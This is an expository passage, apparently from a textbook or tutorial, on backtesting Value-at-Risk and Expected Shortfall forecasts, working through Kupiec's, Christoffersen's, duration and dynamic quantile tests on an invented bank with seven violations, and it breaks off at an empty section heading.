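# Evaluating one-day Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall forecasts

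## What VaR and ES forecasts say, and what it means to check them

Value-at-Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES) measure how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, often a single trading day. VaR is a loss that the portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. ES is the average loss on those rare days. Banks use both measures to limit the risks their traders take and to work out how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Many banks calculate them with their own models, so somebody has to check the models. This check, called a backtest, compares past forecasts with the losses that followed, usually through a statistical test.

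### The two numbers

Write L for tomorrow's loss on the portfolio. Losses count as positive numbers and gains as negative ones, and the level α is a number near one, such as 0.975 or 0.99. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, use this convention and define VaR as the α-quantile of the loss:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

If the loss has a continuous distribution, it exceeds VaR(0.99) with a probability of exactly 1%. ES averages the VaRs at all levels above α:

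ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

For continuous distributions this equals the mean loss given that the loss exceeds VaR, or E[L | L > VaR(α)].

If a loss has a standard normal distribution, its 99% VaR is 2.326. *On approximations of Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall involving kurtosis* (2018) gives the closed form for its ES, which is the normal density at the quantile divided by 1 − α. The density at 2.326 is 0.02665, so the 99% ES is 0.02665/0.01 = 2.665. A trading desk whose daily loss is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of €1 million would report a VaR of €2.33 million and an ES of €2.67 million.

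ES adds little under a normal distribution, since either number can be computed from the other. A Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, has a 99% VaR of 2.61 and an ES of 3.45 when rescaled to the same standard deviation. VaR is 12% higher than under the normal distribution, and ES is 29% higher. VaR rises less because it depends only on where the worst 1% of days begins, not on the size of the losses beyond that point. Liu and Luger (2026), in *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*, give this as one of the weaknesses that led the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, to make ES its main measure for market-risk capital. Nolde and Ziegel explain that the Committee chose a level of 97.5% for ES because the result is close to the 99% VaR under a normal distribution (2.338 against 2.326).

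Much of the literature uses returns, where losses are negative. For example, Liu and Luger's VaR at level 0.01 is the 1% quantile of the return. Flipping its sign and reading the level as 0.99 gives the VaR defined above.

### A forecast about something nobody observes

A bank's VaR forecast for Tuesday concerns the distribution of Tuesday's loss given what the bank knows on Monday evening, such as its positions and how volatile prices have been recently. This is called the conditional distribution. In the definitions, P(Lₜ ≤ x | Fₜ₋₁) replaces P(L ≤ x), where Lₜ is the loss on day t and Fₜ₋₁ is the information available at the end of the day before.

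A bank observes only one loss each day, not the distribution it came from, so it cannot compare its VaR forecast with the true VaR. A loss of 3 against a VaR of 2.3 may come from a bad forecast, or it may have fallen on the one day in a hundred when the loss is expected to exceed even a perfect forecast.

Banks disagree about the VaR of the same portfolio. Every year the European Banking Authority (EBA) has banks calculate the risk of identical made-up portfolios. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banks with internal market-risk models and reports an average VaR dispersion of 14%. For a portfolio with that dispersion, the 75th-percentile VaR is about a third larger than the 25th-percentile VaR. Some of the gap comes from risks that particular models leave out. Still, the banks cannot all be right about the same portfolio, and we can't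 tell from their numbers alone which are.

Whether a forecast is right also depends on the information set behind it. A forecaster who knows that a central bank will announce its decision tomorrow faces a different conditional distribution from one who does not, and each can make the best possible forecast given what they know. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) points out that, as a result, a model can be optimal relative to its own inputs and still produce violations that cluster in time, because the inputs omit something useful.

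### How banks and researchers make the forecasts

The most common method is historical simulation. The bank takes, for example, the last 250 trading days, calculates what its current portfolio would have lost on each, and sorts the results. The 99% VaR is then near the third-largest loss, and the 99% ES is the average of only the two or three largest losses. In the EBA's exercise, 67% of banks used historical simulation, 57% used only the minimum one year of data, and 77% weighted every past day equally. Equal weights make the forecast slow to respond to changes in volatility. If losses are normally distributed and volatility doubles overnight, the chance of violating a VaR that was correct the day before rises from 1% to 12%, and the forecast takes many days of new data to adjust.

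GARCH models react faster because they update the variance every day. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) simulates returns whose variance is 0.075 plus 0.10 times yesterday's squared return plus 0.85 times yesterday's variance. VaR is then the standard deviation times a quantile (2.326 for a normal distribution at 99%), plus the expected loss. Filtered historical simulation keeps the volatility model but takes the quantile from past losses, each divided by its own day's estimated volatility. CAViaR models the quantile directly, without specifying a distribution. In its simplest form, today's VaR is a constant plus a multiple of yesterday's VaR plus a multiple of the absolute value of yesterday's return. CAViaR doesn't produce an ES forecast, as Liu and Luger note, so newer models estimate VaR and ES together.

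### Violations and the two kinds of coverage

Let vₜ be the VaR forecast for day t. A violation is a day on which the loss exceeds the forecast, and the violation indicator records it:

Iₜ = 1 if Lₜ > vₜ, and Iₜ = 0 otherwise

Regulators call such a day an exception. The violation rate is the share of days with Iₜ = 1.

A forecast has correct unconditional coverage if violations occur with probability 1 − α on average over all days. It has correct conditional coverage if P(Iₜ = 1 | Fₜ₋₁) = 1 − α on every day, given what the forecaster knew the day before. Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, but not the reverse. Suppose that half of all days are calm, with mean-zero normal losses of standard deviation 1, and half are turbulent, with standard deviation 2, and that forecasters know the evening before which kind is coming. The correct 99% VaRs are 2.33 and 4.65. A forecaster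 who reports 4.11 every day will see violations on about 2% of turbulent days and almost never on calm ones. This averages out to 1%, so the forecast has correct unconditional coverage even though the violation probability is wrong every day.

*On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulates constant forecasts of this sort, among other scenarios, for both VaR and ES. The reported risk roughly matches the true risk averaged over time, but it can fall far short of the true risk on the days when a bank most needs the forecast.

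If a 99% VaR forecast has correct conditional coverage, its violations are independent and occur with a probability of 1% each day. Nolde and Ziegel call it remarkable that, for one-day forecasts, this holds under essentially no assumptions about the losses. Many VaR tests therefore use only the sequence of zeros and ones that records whether each day had a violation. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, also treats the converse as true, so that violations with the right frequency and no dependence on earlier violations would prove the VaR accurate.

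This claim is too strong. Suppose a bank picks its VaR at random every evening. With probability 99% it reports a VaR so large that no loss could exceed it, and with probability 1% a VaR so far below zero that every outcome exceeds it. Its violations are independent and have exactly the right frequency, but its forecasts are worthless. The claim holds only if violations are independent of everything the forecaster knew, as in the formula in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). Past violations are a small part of that information.

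The indicator also does not record the size of the loss. If VaR is 2.3, a loss of 2.4 and a loss of 24 each count as one violation, so a count of violations cannot show whether an ES forecast was good. Evaluating ES requires the sizes of the losses, but it is also difficult because, as *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) states, ES alone is not elicitable, meaning that no loss function singles out the true ES without using VaR.

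The running example is an invented record. A bank issued 99% VaR forecasts on 250 trading days, about a year, and had 7 violations. Correct forecasts would produce 2.5 on average. The violation rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the expected 1%. Three of the seven violations came the day after another violation, so they also seem to cluster. The last of the 250 days had no violation, so every violation has a following day on record. A method that reacts too slowly to rising volatility would produce this pattern, but correct forecasts would also occasionally produce it by chance.

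### Testing whether a forecast is correct

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the tester assumes is true unless the data provide strong evidence against it. In a VaR backtest, the null hypothesis is usually that the forecasts have one of the two kinds of correct coverage. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In the running example, it is the probability that correct forecasts would produce a count at least as unusual as seven. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 5%, the tester rejects the forecasts.

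A test's size is the probability that it rejects a correct forecast, and its power is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The tester can choose the size, at least approximately. Power depends on how the forecast is wrong and by how much, but most of all on the number of days in the sample.

For VaR at 99% the power is often poor. Campbell quotes calculations that Paul Kupiec published in 1995 for a bank that reports its 97% VaR in place of its 99% VaR, so that it has three times as many violations as it should. With normal losses the reported figure is about 20% too low, and with the fat-tailed t-distribution used earlier about 27%. One year of data exposes this bank only 65% of the time, and two years about 90%. (Campbell gives the rejection threshold for one year as eight violations. The binomial distribution gives 65% for a threshold of seven, and only 50% for eight.)

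Lopez's simulations show what this means for the methods that banks use. He generated returns from the GARCH process described above, computed VaR with several incorrect methods, and ran tests with a size of 5%. The test that only counts violations rejected historical simulation, based on 500 past days, in 23% of 1,000 simulated samples. A test that also looks for violations on consecutive days rejected it in 33%. The counting test rejected a simple weighted average of past squared returns, with most of the weight on recent days, in 5.1% of samples, about as often as it would have rejected correct VaR forecasts. Failing to reject the weighted average probably matters little, because it tracks the true variance closely, but failing to reject historical simulation so often is a more serious problem.

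When a backtest does not reject a forecast, it establishes at most that the data do not clearly contradict the forecast, and with 250 days and a couple of violations that may be very little. Regulators and banks say that the model "passed", which makes it easy to assume that the forecast was shown to be right. A test at the 5% level limits the risk of rejecting a correct forecast to about one in twenty, but it does not limit the risk of failing to reject a wrong one. To limit that risk, the tester would have to know the test's power against every way in which the forecast might be wrong, and Nolde and Ziegel say that this is virtually never possible because there are too many ways. Some errors are also too small to detect. A bank that reports its 98.9% VaR as its 99% VaR will average 2.75 violations a year instead of 2.5, and no test on a year of data can tell the two apart.

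### Correct, or better?

Testing whether a forecast is correct requires different tools from testing which of two forecasts is better. Nolde and Ziegel call the first kind of test a traditional backtest and the second a comparative backtest.

The tools for the first question do not answer the second, so a violation rate closer to 1% or a larger p-value is not a good reason to prefer a model. In the example of calm and turbulent days, the lazy forecaster reports 4.11 every day and a careful one reports 2.33 or 4.65 as the day requires. Both have a violation rate of 1%, so counting violations cannot separate them. In a simulation by Nolde and Ziegel with 5,000 forecast days, some models that assumed the wrong distribution for the daily shocks hit the 1% rate almost exactly. They concluded that violation rates alone are unlikely to be a good basis for choosing between methods.

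Comparing forecasts requires a score calculated each day from the forecast and the realised loss. The score must be strictly consistent, which means that only the true quantile minimises its expected value. The quantile loss has this property for VaR. On average, it would give the careful forecaster a lower (better) score than the lazy one, although their violation rates are the same.

Comparing two forecasts by average loss does not show whether either is good, because one of two bad forecasts will usually have the lower loss. A comparison also requires at least two sets of forecasts. We have only one for the bank with seven violations, so for now we can only test whether those forecasts were correct.

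## Counting violations: the unconditional coverage test

The bank in the running example had seven violations in 250 days, compared with an expected number of about 2.5. Whether this is evidence against its model depends on how much the number of violations varies when the forecasts are correct, which we can calculate exactly for VaR.

### The count under a correct forecast

Write p = 1 − α for the target violation probability, which is 0.01 for a 99% VaR. If a forecast has correct conditional coverage, the chance of a violation is p every day, whatever happened on the days before. The probability of any particular sequence of days is then a product with one factor per day, p for a violation and 1 − p for a quiet day. A sequence of T days with x violations has probability pˣ(1 − p)ᵀ⁻ˣ. Adding up all the sequences that contain x violations gives the binomial distribution:

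P(x violations) = T!/(x!(T − x)!) × pˣ(1 − p)ᵀ⁻ˣ

The violation count has mean Tp and standard deviation √(Tp(1 − p)). For 250 days at 99% these are 2.5 and 1.57, so the count varies a lot relative to its mean. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates the probability of each count. An accurate model has no violations in 8.1% of years, exactly two in 25.7%, and seven or more in 1.4%.

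Seven violations are therefore unusual under a correct forecast, but not extremely rare. If all 43 EU banks with internal models made correct forecasts, we would expect one of them to have seven or more violations roughly every other year.

### Kupiec's test

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed the standard test based on this count. Let π be the true probability of a violation. The null hypothesis is π = p and the alternative is π ≠ p. The test compares how well the two hypotheses fit the record. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* gives the derivation.

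If violations are independent, the probability of the observed sequence is

L(π) = πˣ(1 − π)ᵀ⁻ˣ

Under the null hypothesis this is L(p). Under the alternative π is unknown, so the test uses the value that makes the observed sequence most probable. Setting the derivative of ln L(π) to zero gives x/π = (T − x)/(1 − π), and the solution is π̂ = x/T, the observed violation rate. The test statistic is twice the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

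LR = 2 ln[L(π̂)/L(p)] = 2[x ln(π̂/p) + (T − x) ln((1 − π̂)/(1 − p))]

The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals the target, and it grows as the observed rate moves away from the target in either direction. In large samples, if the null hypothesis is true, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A value drawn from that distribution exceeds 3.84 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when LR is above 3.84.

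For the running example, π̂ = 7/250 = 0.028. The first term is 7 × ln(2.8) = 7.207 and the second is 243 × ln(0.972/0.99) = −4.459. Their sum is 2.748, which means the record is about 16 times as probable with a violation rate of 2.8% as with one of 1%. LR is twice that sum, 5.50, and the p-value is 0.019, so the test rejects the bank's forecasts.

With no violations, the formula contains the logarithm of zero, and Campbell calls the statistic undefined. But it has a finite limit, −2T ln(1 − p), and *Assessment of the size of VaR backtests for small samples* (Kaszyński, Kamiński and Pankratz, 2020) uses that instead. The table gives the statistic for a year of 99% VaR forecasts.

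| Violations in 250 days | LR | p-value | Probability if the forecast is correct | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 | 0.025 | 8.1% | Reject |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.278 | 20.5% | Accept |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.742 | 25.7% | Accept |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.758 | 21.5% | Accept |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.380 | 13.4% | Accept |
| 5 | 1.96 | 0.162 | 6.7% | Accept |
| 6 | 3.56 | 0.059 | 2.7% | Accept |
| 7 | 5.50 | 0.019 | 1.0% | Reject |
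| 8 | 7.73 | 0.005 | 0.3% | Reject |

"Accept" here only means that the test does not reject. Any count above eight also leads to rejection.

The p-values rely on violations being independent. That is doubtful for this bank, because three of its seven violations came the day after another violation. If a single market shock caused several of them, they provide less evidence about the long-run violation rate than seven separate events would. The bank's forecasts may still be wrong, but possibly because they adapt too slowly rather than because VaR is too low on average.

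### The test rejects too many correct forecasts

The table shows that this test rejects a correct forecast with a probability of 9.5%, although its size should be 5%. The 9.5% consists of an 8.1% chance of no violations and a 1.4% chance of seven or more. Most of these false rejections affect banks that had no violations during the year.

The chi-squared distribution is continuous, but the violation count, and therefore the p-value, has only a few likely values. Kaszyński and colleagues measure this coarseness by counting the distinct p-values that a test can produce between 0.01 and 0.1. Kupiec's test on a year of 99% forecasts can produce three, from zero, six and seven violations. Changing the significance level therefore doesn't affect the test's size until the level passes one of these p-values, at which point the size jumps.

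Campbell describes an alternative that measures the distance from the expected count in standard deviations, z = (x − Tp)/√(Tp(1 − p)), and compares it with a normal distribution. The two tests agree in large samples but can disagree in small ones. Over 250 days, the z-test rejects at six or more violations (six give z = 2.22) but never for too few, because even zero violations give z = −1.59. Its true size is 4.1%. A bank with six violations therefore fails the z-test but passes the other test at the same nominal level.

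### Exact and simulated critical values

Since the binomial distribution is known, we can use it to choose the rejection region directly. To keep the size of Kupiec's test below 5%, the critical value must be above 5.03, so that a year without violations no longer leads to rejection. The test then rejects only at seven or more violations and has a size of 1.4%. This is well below the 5% the tester was willing to accept, but no other critical value brings the size closer to 5% without exceeding it.

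Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, use simulation to give the test an exact size. They generate 9,999 artificial records in which violations are independent and have the target probability, calculate the statistic for each, and rank the bank's statistic among them. Many of the simulated statistics will equal the bank's, so they break ties with a random number attached to each statistic. Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2013), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, use a simpler version, adding a normal random number with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the violation count and simulating critical values for the result.

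Both methods achieve the intended size, but they can make the result depend on a random draw. With Christoffersen and Pelletier's tie-breaking, a test at 5% would reject a year without violations about 45% of the time, depending only on the draw, so two analysts with the same record could reach opposite conclusions. This hardly matters in a simulation study, where the aim is to compare tests fairly over thousands of samples. For a single bank, it seems better to report only the exact binomial probability, which is 1.4% for seven or more violations.

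### How often wrong forecasts pass

A model with a true violation rate of 2%, twice the target, will have between one and six violations in 76% of years, and so pass Kupiec's test. A model with a rate of 3% still passes in about 37% of years. The test therefore detects it about 63% of the time, which is consistent with the 65% that Campbell quotes for a 255-day year.

The test rarely detects smaller errors. Lopez, in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, reports Kupiec's finding that with 250 to 500 days of data, the test generally rejects forecasts with a violation rate of nine-tenths of the target no more than 10% of the time.

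A lower cut-off would catch more bad models but also reject more good ones. With a cut-off of five violations, the test would miss only 12.8% of models with a 3% violation rate, but it would reject 10.8% of accurate models for having too many violations. The Basel Committee concludes that no single cut-off keeps both errors low, and its rule uses three zones instead.

### More violations, more power

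The small number of violations limits the test, rather than the number of days as such. Using a longer record or testing VaR at a lower level gives more violations. The next table gives exact binomial results for Kupiec's test with the usual threshold of 3.84.

| VaR level | Days | Expected violations | Counts that pass | Rejects a correct forecast | Rejects one with twice the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
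| 99% | 250 | 2.5 | 1–6 | 9.5% | 24% |
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 2–9 | 7.1% | 54% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 5–16 | 5.5% | 78% |
| 97.5% | 250 | 6.25 | 3–11 | 7.4% | 60% |
| 95% | 250 | 12.5 | 7–19 | 5.9% | 88% |

For a correct 99% VaR model, the standard deviation of the annual violation count is 63% of its mean, so a doubled violation rate is hard to tell from bad luck. This ratio falls to 39% at the 97.5% level and 28% at 95%. On average, a year of correct 95% forecasts produces as many violations as five years of correct 99% forecasts. The test's size is also closer to its nominal level at these lower confidence levels, because a sample with no violations is very unlikely.

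Campbell notes that longer records reduce how often anyone can assess the model. Over four years, a bank will probably also have changed its portfolio and its model, so a rejection may concern a method it no longer uses.

The gain from a lower level is smaller than it appears in the table, because doubling the violation rate takes a larger error in VaR at 95% than at 99%. Suppose instead that losses are normal and a bank underestimates their standard deviation by 19%, so its VaR is 19% too low at every level. The violation rates are then 3% at the 99% level, 5.7% at 97.5% and 9.2% at 95%. With a year of data, Kupiec's test rejects these forecasts with probabilities of 63%, 76% and 77%. Most of the gain comes from moving to 97.5%, and part of that gain arises only because the test at 99% rejects for too many violations only when the excess is large.

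A test at a lower confidence level also checks a different claim. Suppose a bank has the right volatility but assumes normal losses, when losses actually follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. Its 99% VaR is too low, and losses exceed it on 1.5% of days. Its 95% VaR is slightly too high, with violations on 4.4% of days, so with enough data a test at 95% would reject the model as too cautious.

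One compromise is to count violations at several VaR levels at once. Campbell sorts each day's result into one of four bins, bounded by the 99%, 95% and 90% VaRs, and uses Pearson's chi-squared test to compare the number of days in each bin with the number expected. In 1,000 simulated years with changing volatility, this test rejected a constant-volatility model in 33.3% of samples, compared with 25.5% for Kupiec's test at 99%. It rejected historical simulation in 14.8% of samples, compared with 11.8% for Kupiec's test. These improvements are small, and the test requires the bank to report VaR at more than one level.

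### One side or both

Kupiec's test counts both too few and too many violations as errors. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model describes losses accurately. It also suits a bank's management, since VaR forecasts that are too high tie up capital and keep traders from taking risks the bank could bear. Ziggel and colleagues point out that regulators and risk-averse investors care mainly about too many violations, which indicate underestimated risk, and so need a one-sided test.

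For a year of 99% forecasts, the exact one-sided test at the 5% level rejects at six or more violations and has a size of 4.1%. It detects a doubled violation rate 38% of the time and a tripled one 76% of the time, compared with 24% and 63% for Kupiec's test. It achieves this with the same data by giving up the ability to detect forecasts that are too cautious.

Ziggel and colleagues found the same in simulations with 10,000 samples per setting, where the true violation rate was between 1.1 and 2 times the target. With simulated critical values, their two-sided test and Kupiec's had very similar power, and the one-sided test had more power than both in the vast majority of settings. A supervisor who only wants to detect understated risk has little reason to use the two-sided version.

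Testing only for too many violations loses little in a single year anyway, because a year without violations is weak evidence that a model is too cautious. A correct model has a one-in-twelve chance of producing such a year. Two in a row are stronger evidence, since a correct model has only a 0.7% chance of no violations in 500 days.

### What the count leaves out

A count of violations ignores how far losses went beyond VaR, and no refinement of the count test can fix this, because a VaR forecast concerns only how often violations occur. Christoffersen and Pelletier consider this a major drawback of VaR itself.

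The count is also a poor measure of how informative the forecasts were, since a constant VaR can have the right violation rate. A bank can even manipulate the count. If it has had five violations by September, it can report a very high VaR for the rest of the year and be almost certain to pass, though those later forecasts would be useless as estimates of risk.

Finally, the test statistic does not depend on the order of the days. Campbell argues that four violations in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time, yet over 250 days Kupiec's test accepts the model with four violations and rejects the one with eight. For the bank with seven violations, the statistic is 5.50 whether they occur on consecutive days or seven weeks apart.

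## Do violations cluster or follow a pattern? Conditional coverage and dynamic quantile tests

Three of the bank's seven violations came the day after another violation. Taking this timing into account requires a different test. Several tests do this, and they differ mainly in which past information they use to predict violations.

### Why correct forecasts rarely produce runs

On Monday evening the forecaster knows whether Monday's loss exceeded the VaR. Under correct conditional coverage, the probability of a violation on Tuesday is therefore the target p whatever the pattern of earlier violations, which makes violations independent over time. At the 99% level, the probability of violations on both days of a given consecutive pair is 1 in 10,000. A year of 250 trading days contains 249 such pairs, so only about 2.4% of years with correct forecasts have violations on two consecutive days.

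Violations cluster when VaR lags behind volatility, as it does in historical simulation with equal weights. If volatility doubles, the probability of a violation rises to 12% before VaR adjusts. At that rate, twenty days produce 2.4 violations on average, about as many as correct forecasts produce in a year.

In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most of the literature tested only unconditional coverage and assumed a constant error variance even where this was clearly wrong. He aimed to test conditional coverage instead.

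### Christoffersen's Markov test

The test's alternative hypothesis is that violations follow a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of a violation today depends on whether there was one yesterday, but on nothing earlier. To apply it, sort every day except the first by what happened on that day and the day before. The running example gives these counts:

| | Quiet today | Violation today | Total |
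|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet yesterday | 238 | 4 | 242 |
| Violation yesterday | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Let nᵢⱼ be the number of days in state j that followed a day in state i, where state 1 is a violation and state 0 is no violation. The estimated probability of a violation after a day without one is π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) = 4/242, or 1.7%. After a violation, it is π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) = 3/7, or 43%. If violations are independent, both estimate the same probability, and the best single estimate is π = 7/249, or 2.8%.

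The independence statistic compares the fit of two probabilities with the fit of one:

LR(ind) = 2[n₀₀ ln(1 − π₀₁) + n₀₁ ln π₀₁ + n₁₀ ln(1 − π₁₁) + n₁₁ ln π₁₁ − (n₀₀ + n₁₀) ln(1 − π) − (n₀₁ + n₁₁) ln π]

For this bank, the log-likelihood is −25.16 with two probabilities and −31.90 with one. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 13.5. If violations are independent, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples, so the p-value is 0.0002.

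This statistic says nothing about whether the violation rate is right, because π can take any value. Adding Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of conditional coverage:

LR(cc) = LR(uc) + LR(ind)

LR(uc) is 5.5, so the joint statistic is about 19. The null hypothesis now sets two probabilities to 1%, so the chi-squared distribution has two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99. The test rejects the forecasts by a wide margin.

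The chi-squared approximation is doubtful with only seven violations, but for clustering we can check it by counting arrangements. If seven violations fall at random among 250 days, the probability that three or more of them come the day after another violation is about 1 in 3,800. The approximation turns out to be good here, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the runs.

The two rows of the table also suggest that the model reacts too slowly to large losses. The bank had four violations after quiet days. A correct forecast would produce 2.4 on average, and four or more about 22% of the time, so four is not unusual. Most of the excess comes from the days after a violation. Raising VaR by the same percentage every day would reduce the number of violations, but it would leave the bank with too much capital on quiet days and possibly still too little in a crisis. A model that reacts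 faster would be a better remedy.

### What the Markov test misses

Suppose the same bank's seven violations fell on alternate days, all within thirteen trading days. They are clearly clustered, but no violation directly follows another, so n₁₁ is zero and LR(ind) is only 0.41, far too low to reject independence. The statistic would be the same if the violations were a month apart.

In a short sample, the result of the independence test therefore depends on whether two violations fall on consecutive days. With two, three or four violations in a year, a single consecutive pair raises the statistic to 7.5, 5.4 or 4.1, all above the critical value of 3.84. With five violations, one pair gives only 3.2, which is too low to reject. The test seldom rejects correct forecasts because they rarely produce pairs, but it also seldom rejects the many bad forecasts that rarely produce them.

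The lazy forecaster from the first section, who reports the same VaR on calm and turbulent days, is an example. Suppose calm and turbulent periods each last for months. After a violation, the period is almost certainly turbulent, but the chance of another violation the next day is still only 2%. Over 1,000 days, this forecaster would average 0.2 pairs of consecutive violations, compared with 0.1 for a correct forecaster, so the Markov test has almost no chance of detecting the error.

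One way to look further back is to test several autocorrelations at once. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Christoffersen, Berkowitz and Pelletier, 2009) suggests the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether the first few autocorrelations of a series are all zero. With five lags, it covers dependence within a trading week.

### Durations between violations

Another approach is to measure the number of days from one violation to the next. If forecasts are correct, a duration of d days requires d − 1 quiet days followed by a violation, so

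P(D = d) = (1 − p)ᵈ⁻¹p

If violations are independent and each day's violation probability is p, the number of days from one violation to the next follows a geometric distribution. At the 99% level, its mean is 100 days and its median is 69. The distribution is memoryless, so the probability of a violation tomorrow given none since the last one (the hazard rate) is p however long the bank has gone without one. If violations cluster, there are too many short durations and too many very long ones, and the hazard rate falls as time passes since the last violation.

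Christoffersen and Pelletier test this with the Weibull distribution, whose parameter b determines the shape of the hazard rate. The hazard is constant if b = 1 and falls over time if b < 1, so the test compares the likelihoods with and without the restriction b = 1. For a joint test of conditional coverage, the constant hazard must also equal p. The durations before the first violation and after the last are incomplete, so the likelihood uses only the fact that they lasted at least as long as observed. For the bank with violations on alternate days, all six complete durations would be two days, although a correct forecast produces a duration of two days or less only 2% of the time.

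The Weibull distribution is continuous, but durations are whole numbers of days. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore also use a discrete version, which they call the geometric test, in which the hazard on day d is proportional to dᵇ⁻¹. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: A GMM Duration-Based Test* (Candelon, Colletaz and colleagues, 2011) avoids choosing an alternative distribution. It takes polynomials whose expected value is zero if durations are geometric, and tests whether their sample averages are close to zero.

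Duration tests gain power when the dependence lasts for weeks and there are enough violations to measure the gaps between them. A year of 99% forecasts often has too few. If the forecasts are correct, 29% of years have fewer than two violations and so no complete duration. In *Asymptotic properties of duration-based VaR backtests*, Malecka (2022) reports that two newer duration tests have outstanding power but that the industry has not adopted them, possibly because nobody had supplied ready-to-use distributions.

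### The dynamic quantile test

All these tests use only the record of violations, so they cannot detect a pattern that this record does not contain. For example, the random forecaster from the first section reports an absurdly low VaR with probability 1% and an absurdly high one otherwise. Count, Markov and duration tests will reject this forecaster no more often than a perfect one, even though anyone who sees the reported VaR knows almost for certain whether there will be a violation.

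To detect this, Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, proposed the dynamic quantile (DQ) test, which can use any information available the evening before. Start by subtracting the target probability from each violation indicator:

Hitₜ = Iₜ − p

At the 99% level, Hitₜ is 0.99 on a day with a violation and −0.01 on any other day. If the forecast is correct, Hitₜ has an expected value of zero given anything known the day before, so no variable known by then should help predict it.

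Next, choose q such variables for each day and collect them in a row Xₜ. In their application, Engle and Manganelli use six: a constant, the values of Hit on the previous four days, and the VaR forecast vₜ itself. Regress Hitₜ on these variables by ordinary least squares. For a correct forecast the true coefficients are all zero, including the constant. The test statistic is the sum of the squared fitted values, divided by the variance of Hitₜ under the null hypothesis:

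DQ = Hit′X(X′X)⁻¹X′Hit / (p(1 − p))

Here Hit is the column of daily values and X is the matrix with rows Xₜ. In large samples DQ follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom if the forecasts are correct. With six variables, a test at the 5% level rejects when DQ exceeds 12.59. (The formula printed in the article for out-of-sample forecasts has an extra factor of one over the number of days. Anyone who codes it that way will get a statistic close to zero and almost never reject.)

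A constant and the VaR forecast are enough regressors to detect the random forecaster. If the low report came up on two days in a year, the regression predicts Hitₜ perfectly, with 0.99 on those two days and −0.01 on the other 248. The sum of squares is 2 × 0.9801 + 248 × 0.0001 = 1.985, and dividing by 0.0099 gives a DQ of 200, against a critical value of 5.99. The forecaster escapes detection only in the 8% of years when the low report never comes up, because the VaR forecast is then constant and adds no information to the regression.

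Engle and Manganelli call this unrealistic example an extreme case of measurement error, which is common. Any noise in a VaR estimate changes the probability of a violation given the estimate. Suppose losses are standard normal, so that the true VaR is always 2.33, and a bank reports 2.10 or 2.86 with equal probability. The violation probabilities are then 1.8% and 0.2%, which average to 1%. Violations are again independent, and only the VaR forecast helps to predict them. This more realistic error is much harder to detect. Under the large-sample approximation, a DQ test with a constant and the VaR forecast rejects at the 5% level about 18% of the time with 250 days of data and about 60% with 1,000.

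### Choosing what to put in the regression

Each variable in the regression tests for a different error. The constant tests the violation rate, lagged values of Hit test for clustering, and the VaR forecast tests for noise and for forecasts that move too much or too little. Engle and Manganelli also suggest including volatility estimates, such as a rolling standard deviation or the output of a GARCH model, and an indicator for each calendar year to test whether every year had the right share of violations.

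The DQ test can detect the lazy forecaster if the regression includes a volatility estimate. That forecaster's VaR never changes, so it adds nothing to the regression beyond the constant, and yesterday's violation adds very little. With a variable that marks turbulent days, the test's large-sample power is about 80% at 1,000 days.

Each additional variable adds a degree of freedom and raises the critical value, from 5.99 with two variables to 12.59 with six, so it lowers the test's power unless it helps to predict violations. Nolde and Ziegel got good results with one or two variables in their simulations. The tester has to fix the list of variables before looking at the record, rather than try many and report whichever gives a rejection. Twenty useless variables tested separately at the 5% level should produce about one false rejection.

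Engle and Manganelli tested four versions of their CAViaR model on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500, using 2,892 days to estimate the models and the next 500 to test them. One version, the adaptive model, raises VaR by about the same amount after every violation, however large the loss, and lowers it very slowly otherwise. For the S&P 500, it had six violations of its 99% VaR in the test period, where five were expected. A test based only on the number of violations would not reject the model, but the DQ test did, with a p-value of 0.0035. Another version had nine violations, further from the expected five, but the DQ test did not reject it at the 1% level because its p-value was 0.019.

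The result did not carry over to the 95% level, where the adaptive model was the only one of the four that the DQ test did not reject for the S&P 500 at the 1% significance level. Engle and Manganelli suggest that the tail may behave differently further out. The 500 days, which ended in a burst of high volatility, may also be too few to rank the models.

The out-of-sample version of the test needs only the reported VaRs and the portfolio's results, so a supervisor can run it without knowing how the bank made its forecasts. Testing a model on the data used to fit it requires a different variance, because the fitting affects the violations.

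### Linear regression or logit

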